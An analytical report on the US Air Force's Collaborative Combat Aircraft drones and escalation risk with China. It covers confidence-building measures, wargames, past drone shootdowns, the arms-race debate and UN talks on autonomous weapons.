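Confidence-building measures are agreed or declared rules of conduct meant to prevent incidents and misunderstandings between rival forces. In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examined how they could apply to uncrewed ships and aircraft. He found large gaps in the rules that the United States and China already have.

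Under a 2014 US-China agreement on encounters at sea and in the air, commanders are not to shine lasers at people. The agreement has no equivalent rule against blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its control link, and its definitions appear to leave out uncrewed warships. A 2015 supplement covers encounters between aircraft, but its rules for avoiding collisions are ambiguous for drones and give little guidance on encounters between two drones. Drones may also lack the equipment to communicate on the usual radio frequencies. A CCA that met a Chinese drone over the South China Sea would therefore have few clear rules to follow.

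Shugart worked with Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution to test possible remedies in a tabletop exercise with a group of experts. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* gives the scenario, which was set six years ahead. An American carrier group went to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions in the South China Sea, and both powers sent large numbers of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. Shugart had drafted options of increasing ambition:

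- **A declaration.** The United States, alone or with allies, would announce that it will apply the existing rules to its uncrewed ships and aircraft.
- **Small changes to existing agreements.** The United States and China would extend them explicitly to uncrewed systems.
- **A new agreement.** The two countries would ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems, warn each other when they lost control of one, and set up areas where such systems must be unarmed.

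The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt rules even if China refused to join or broke its promises. Shugart argues that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its drones to follow such rules anyway. He also argues that a public declaration would put pressure on China, and that predictable American drones would cause fewer accidents even if Chinese ones remained unpredictable. He concedes that China might become more suspicious of rules the United States had written first.

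A declaration is worth making mainly because it has few drawbacks. An exercise can show that American experts find the idea sensible, but not that Chinese commanders would change their behavior. Shugart wrote the options and helped convene the players, so the result is not an independent test of his proposals.

CCA would make some of the more ambitious rules hard to check. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Shugart recommends rules about things the other side can observe, such as a drone's position, its markings and, in some cases, its weapons. General Atomics' CCA can carry its missile in an internal bay, so a Chinese pilot flying alongside could not tell whether it was armed. Shugart also writes that outsiders cannot readily verify whether a drone is flying itself or how its software will respond to a threat. This undermines the signals that players sent in the RAND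 game, because a government that gives its drones more freedom to fire accepts the danger immediately, while its rival may not notice or believe the change.

The measures may also fail in a serious crisis, when leaders need them most. Shugart warns that either side could set them aside, and his proposals would let both sides suspend everything except the ban on nuclear weapons. Because of the restraint that Lin-Greenberg found, harassing or shooting down a drone gives a government a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a response stronger than a protest but weaker than killing a crew. A rule that protected drones would remove this option, which leaders under pressure might prefer to keep.

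Even so, rules that fail to stop a clash can make it less deadly. India and China had agreements limiting weapons along their disputed border. The agreements did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but CNAS thinks they may have kept the death toll down, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs rather than guns.

### The one wargame about CCA

*The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes the Mitchell Institute's July 2023 game. Air Force and industry experts formed three American teams and planned the first two weeks of an air campaign to defend Taiwan. China specialists played the opposing side. The American teams chose from a set of imagined CCA designs and worked out how to use them with crewed aircraft.

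All three teams sent large numbers of CCAs ahead of the crewed fighters to disrupt Chinese air defenses. In the first few days they used cheap, expendable models as decoys and jammers to expose Chinese radars and draw missiles away from crewed aircraft. Some of these drones took off by rocket from sites in the Philippines and Japan's Ryukyu Islands. Later the teams relied more on reusable CCAs with larger loads of weapons. The experts agreed that CCAs should add to the fighter force rather than replace any of it.

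This is evidence that experienced planners can find good uses for CCA, which supports one step in the argument for deterrence by denial. It is weaker evidence about the aircraft the Air Force ordered in June, because the expendable, rocket-launched drones were a different kind of aircraft. Browne and colleagues have criticized the game's assumptions, and the Mitchell Institute favors a larger Air Force budget.

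The game was designed to measure combat effectiveness, not escalation. It started with a war already under way, so it could not show whether CCA would have prevented that war or helped to start it. Yet some of the recommendations drawn from it would affect escalation. Gunzinger and colleagues see an advantage in China being unable to tell which drones carry weapons and having to treat them all as threats. This uncertainty would help the United States in a war, but in a crisis it could lead a Chinese commander to fire at a harmless decoy. Shugart, by contrast, wants each side to recognize what the other's drones are doing.

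The experts also wanted CCAs that could operate with other drones instead of only supporting crewed aircraft. This would require more advanced autonomy and bring the program closer to the conditions of the RAND game.

### Why drones calmed one game and escalated another

Lin-Greenberg and RAND tested different parts of a crisis. Lin-Greenberg's games measured how people respond to losing a drone. The shooting was over, a script controlled the enemy, and players had half an hour to discuss what to do next, during which no machine could fire again. RAND's game explored what can happen when machines carry out some of the responses. Autonomous systems belonging to several countries could act before people had understood what was happening.

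Lin-Greenberg's teams proposed strikes only when Americans had died, and Wong also saw the RAND game change once people had been killed. Drones seem to soften retaliation as long as only machines are lost and people have time to decide. None of the five studies varied both whether there was a crew and how freely the software could fire, so nobody has measured how much of this effect would remain if the drones could shoot back on their own.

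Suppose a Chinese fighter shoots down a CCA near Taiwan while a second CCA flies nearby. If the second aircraft needs a pilot's approval to fire, and the pilot holds back, American commanders are in roughly the same situation as Lin-Greenberg's drone teams and may settle for a protest. If its software can return fire without approval, it may kill the Chinese pilot before those commanders have met, and leaders in Beijing would then have to decide how to respond to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

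## What has happened so far: drone shootdowns and the US-China build-up

No CCA has fought a real opponent or been shot down. The recorded incidents involve older drones that people control from the ground. Governments that lost these drones have mostly reacted the way players did in Lin-Greenberg's wargames.

### What governments did after losing a drone

The World calls two Turkish shootdowns in 2015, one of a drone and one of a crewed aircraft, "a grim A-B test." In October Turkey shot down a drone that had crossed its border from Syria. American officials thought it was Russian, but Russia denied losing one and did not retaliate. In November a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber in the same border region. Rebels killed one of the two crew as he came down by parachute, and a Russian marine died in the rescue attempt. Russia responded with airstrikes in Syria, new air defense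 missiles there and economic sanctions on Turkey.

The comparison is imperfect, since the bomber was also worth far more than the drone. Moscow could pretend that nothing had happened because the drone carried no pilot. The United States would find it harder to disown a CCA, because its wreckage would be easy to identify.

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone that cost well over $100 million. President Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites. He said he called them off ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that about 150 people would die, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States instead imposed new sanctions and, according to press reports, attacked Iranian military computers. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a nearby American patrol plane with 35 people on board.

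Both governments distinguished between destroying a machine and killing people, regardless of the drone's price. This is encouraging for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which cost nearly $30 million each. But Trump's account suggests that the United States came within minutes of killing people over a drone.

The next well-known case was a collision over the Black Sea on March 14, 2023. Two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper, and one of them struck the drone's propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched, and later gave the fighter pilots medals. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador and released the drone's video, and the two defense ministers spoke by phone the next day. American drones were soon flying over the Black Sea again.

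Countries also use force more readily against intruding drones than against intruding crewed aircraft. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes 2025) notes that NATO countries usually try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory. When three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. Lin-Greenberg told Dizikes that drones make leaders more willing to use force, but that the resulting confrontations have not necessarily escalated.

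### The Iran war and the flights near Taiwan

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 shows how many drones a government is willing to lose. Iran had shot down 30 US Reapers by early July, according to a US official cited in ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). By mid-August the United States had lost at least 45, about a quarter of its fleet, according to Washington Post figures in DeCamp's *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (2026). It had already lost more than 20 others in its campaigns in Yemen in 2024 and 2025. Army Recognition's *U.S. Military Records 81 Aircraft Lost or Damaged in Iran War* (2026) cites a Congressional Research Service list on which Reapers make up more than half of the 81 aircraft.

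These losses show that commanders will keep sending drones where air defenses are shooting them down. They can't show whether losing a drone calms a crisis, because the United States was already bombing Iran. They also support Lin-Greenberg's warning that restraint may weaken once losses become serious. Ynet's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials worried the campaign was using up drones and missiles faster than industry could replace them. Losing a quarter of a fleet of 150 CCAs would mean losing about 38 aircraft, worth more than $1.1 billion at $30 million each.

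Encounters near Taiwan have so far ended without a shootdown. In August, Japanese fighters intercepted a Chinese TB-001, a propeller drone that can carry weapons, along with a crewed electronic warfare plane, as Satam (2026) reported in *Japan Intercepts Chinese TB-001 ‘Twin-Tailed Scorpion’ Drone Over East China Sea*. On December 3, another TB-001 flew between Taiwan and Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island, into the Pacific and back the same way. Japan again sent up fighters, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's notice on Chinese military flights, *中国軍機の動向について* (2026).

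Neither side has lost an aircraft in these encounters, but only Japan risks pilots, because it sends crewed fighters to meet the drones. The flights also have a military purpose beyond surveillance. In early November, Japan intercepted a WZ-7, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone. Satam (2026) notes in *Japan Intercepts Chinese WZ-7 High-Altitude Drones Flying Through Miyako Strait* that Chinese state media describe such drones as helping the army, navy and missile forces find targets.

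These incidents are weak evidence about CCA. The Global Hawk was unarmed, and the Reaper over the Black Sea was too slow to escape the fighters and unable to fight them. People on the ground controlled both, so neither case shows how software would react to an attack. In every case the drone was the target or the intruder, and no drone killed a pilot, as an armed CCA could. Lin-Greenberg himself says that questions about more autonomous drones remain unanswered. The incidents suggest only that the United States would probably show some restraint if it lost a CCA outside a war and nobody died.

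### The arms race argument

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue, as Altmann and Sauer do, that taking people out of combat makes war politically easier. They expect rivals of similar strength to fight more small conflicts, any of which could grow. They think better technology makes this worse, because more capable machines can replace more people. They also fear that the military value of such weapons will draw the major powers into an arms race while the public pays little attention. Their examples include the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental American "loyal wingman" and a forerunner of CCA.

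The authors are neuroscientists and AI researchers, and they base their argument on other people's work rather than new data. Their main recommendation is also more favorable to CCA than their title suggests. They want countries to use autonomous weapons only in formations that include people, and a CCA that stays with a crewed fighter meets that condition.

Arms control groups worry more about haste. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years to counter China's advantage in "mass." Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, identified CCA as the project furthest along and reported fears that rushed software could cause catastrophic accidents. Brett Darcey of Shield AI, which is now competing to supply CCA software, called it "dangerous" to design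 the software before the aircraft existed.

These are the main public steps on each side since the Valkyrie appeared:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Valkyrie makes its first flights | |
| 2021–2022 | | State-owned Feihong shows models of its FH-97 and FH-97A wingman drones |
| August 2023 | Hicks announces the plan for thousands of autonomous systems | |
| April 2024 | Air Force picks two companies to build test CCAs | |
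| August 2025 | General Atomics' CCA first flies | |
| September 3, 2025 | | Beijing parade includes two large uncrewed fighters and at least two smaller wingman drones |
| October 2025 | Anduril's CCA first flies | |
| December 2025 | Pentagon's annual report on China's military | |
| June 2026 | Air Force awards CCA production contracts | |
| October 2026 | F-22 pilot directs a CCA in flight | Military announces the first shipboard takeoff and landing of the GJ-21 stealth drone |
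| November 2026 | General Atomics' CCA launches a missile from its internal bay | Footage promotes the GJ-11 stealth drone's first live-fire strike and its flights with crewed fighters |
| December 2026 | | FH-97A appears at an air show as a full-size aircraft, with photos of it flying |

The Chinese column relies heavily on state media and photographs. Satam (2026) pointed out in *China Claims GJ-21 Naval UCAV has Flown from Type 076 Sichuan LHD* that China's military released no pictures of the GJ-21's flight from the assault ship Sichuan. Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, treats the live-fire strike as something Beijing is advertising. The American column is easier to check, but the Air Force also chooses what to publicize.

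### Are the two countries reacting to each other?

American officials say they are reacting to China, though mostly to its armed forces as a whole. Asia Times attributes CCA to the imbalance in crewed aircraft. It cites a count of about 2,400 combat aircraft in China's air force, with 15 brigades flying the J-20 stealth fighter, while the US Air Force has about 800 active-duty fighters ready for combat. The Pentagon's December 2025 report said China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Either the imbalance or China's Taiwan goal would give the Air Force a reason to buy more aircraft even if China had no wingman drones.

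The clearest reaction to Chinese drones came after the September 2025 parade. Pentagon officials concluded that the American program was behind China's, according to OODA Loop's *Mutually Automated Destruction*, a summary of an April 2026 New York Times article. StrategyPage's *Weapons* adds that Anduril started production in Ohio three months early, partly to close the gap. Anduril also had a commercial reason to hurry, because the Air Force had not yet awarded the production contracts. The Air Force had planned most of the purchase in 2024, before the parade.

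The evidence on the Chinese side is mostly about design. The FH-97 of 2021 looked much like the Valkyrie, and the FH-97A of 2022 looked like Boeing Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Newdick 2026, *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft*). This suggests that Chinese engineers follow foreign programs closely, but it doesn't show that China would have bought fewer drones if the United States had bought fewer.

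China's large combat drones are the best evidence that the build-up is not a simple race. The GJ-11 is a stealthy flying wing built to attack ground targets, and the biggest of the uncrewed fighters in the parade was about the size of China's J-10, a crewed single-engine jet. The Pentagon has no publicly known equivalent of either, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. The US once led in this field. Its Air Force and Navy tested stealthy combat drones in the 2000s, but the Air Force had publicly lost interest by the early 2010s and the Navy gave up soon afterwards, while China continued to develop them.

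Asked in September 2024 about the US gap in flying-wing combat drones, General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said the service was focused on drones that work with crewed aircraft. *No Flying Wing UCAVs Being Developed By U.S. Air Force* (Trevithick, 2024) also quotes him as saying "we have some capabilities" for independent missions, which may hint at secret work. Unless that work is large, the two countries have not been matching each other's purchases of flying-wing drones, because China did not slow down when the United States stopped building them, and China's progress did not lead the United States to resume.

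The gap could still matter for escalation, because a drone that flies far from any crewed aircraft is more likely to lose contact with the people controlling it, which gives its owner more reason to let the software decide. Nobody outside China knows whether the large fighters are meant to work alone, and photographs can't show how their software behaves.

Even for the smaller FH-97A, it is unclear how much the drone would decide without a person. Newdick reports Feihong's claim that it can detect and engage targets by itself once a person has authorized the action. That could mean a person authorizes an attack on a particular aircraft, which would resemble what the US Air Force describes for CCA, or authorizes a hunt over an area and lets the drone pick the target, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

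### Is the build-up unusually fast, and has testing suffered?

The Air Force's annual request for CCA grew from $392 million in fiscal 2024, by Klare's figures, to $2.58 billion for fiscal 2027, more than six times as much. But most programs grow steeply when they move from development to production, and this one is still small. The 2027 request equals about a quarter of 1 percent of the $1 trillion defense budget that the Brennan Center gives for fiscal 2026. That budget rose more than 13 percent in a year, so the increase in American military spending extends well beyond drones.

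The schedule is also quick by American standards. Anduril's CCA flew about 18 months after the Air Force chose the company to build test aircraft, while the F-35, a far more complicated crewed jet, first flew five years after its development contract. China has developed its drones more slowly than the parade suggests. Feihong took about five years to go from a model of the FH-97 to public photographs of the FH-97A in flight. An early version of the GJ-11 flew in 2013, but China did not publicize the drone's first live strike until 2026.

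Neither country has published enough to settle whether it cut testing short in its haste. The US Air Force ordered production two months after a test aircraft crashed and before either CCA had fired a missile. An F-22 pilot directed Anduril's aircraft in a demonstration (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*), but this also came after the production contracts. The Air Force still has to choose its main software supplier.

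The Pentagon has long bought aircraft while still testing them, which led to expensive repairs on early F-35s. The practice is risky, but it doesn't prove that fear of China made the Air Force skip a test. The more important test will come before squadrons take the aircraft into a crisis. The Air Force could still delay deployment if the software performs badly, although the contracts make a delay more expensive and embarrassing.

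### Whether "arms race" is the right label

In 2015 AI researchers warned in an open letter that an arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Scharre disputed the term "arms race" in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that AI was only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He called the contest an "adoption competition," won by the military that learns to use the technology best.

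Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang take up his argument in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon that rivals can count, and spending on military AI is growing far more slowly than spending in past arms races. They say the competition may be an ordinary security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, or two militaries modernizing at the same time. They add that arms races don't reliably cause wars, but are most dangerous between countries that are already rivals, as the United States and China are.

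"Security dilemma" fits the evidence better. In May the Chinese military's newspaper objected to Japan's plans for drones on its southern islands. Tokyo describes them as coastal defense, but Beijing sees an offensive purpose, according to *Why does the PLA object to Japan's drone plans* (Zheng, 2026). Chinese planners could see CCAs on those islands the same way.

Chinese statements show both worry and ambition. In 2019, The Verge's *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war* described experts and politicians who feared the consequences of rushing to put AI into weapons. This month, *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept* (Fan and Liang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, covered models of a light fighter with crewed and uncrewed versions. Fu Qianshao, a Chinese military analyst, told the newspaper that he knew of no precedent for building both versions of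 a current fighter on one production line.

The critics' concerns remain even if the build-up isn't called an arms race. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' argument about the political risks of going to war would hold even if only one country bought drones. Scharre still fears "an arms race in speed," in which each side gives its software more authority because it expects the other to do so. Such a race would barely show up in budgets or aircraft counts, and for CCA it could take the form of a software update.

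### Talks and rules

The United States and China have agreed on very little that would limit these aircraft. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover conventional drones. In February 2026 both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 governments supported at a summit in Spain.

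Some American deterrence analysts would not want a broader agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that China would ignore rules on AI at home while using them to slow its rivals. This is a serious objection to limits on software, but a weaker one to rules like Shugart's, which cover behavior that each side can observe.

On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, governments at UN talks in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

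The effect of a ban will depend largely on how it defines autonomous weapons. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described them as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. Such a ban would not affect CCA or any drone that China is known to have. A rule that a person must approve each target would allow CCA as the Air Force now describes it, but would forbid the software update that critics fear most, which would let it attack without that approval. The experts' two-year period ends in November 2028, before the Air Force expects to have its first 150 aircraft.
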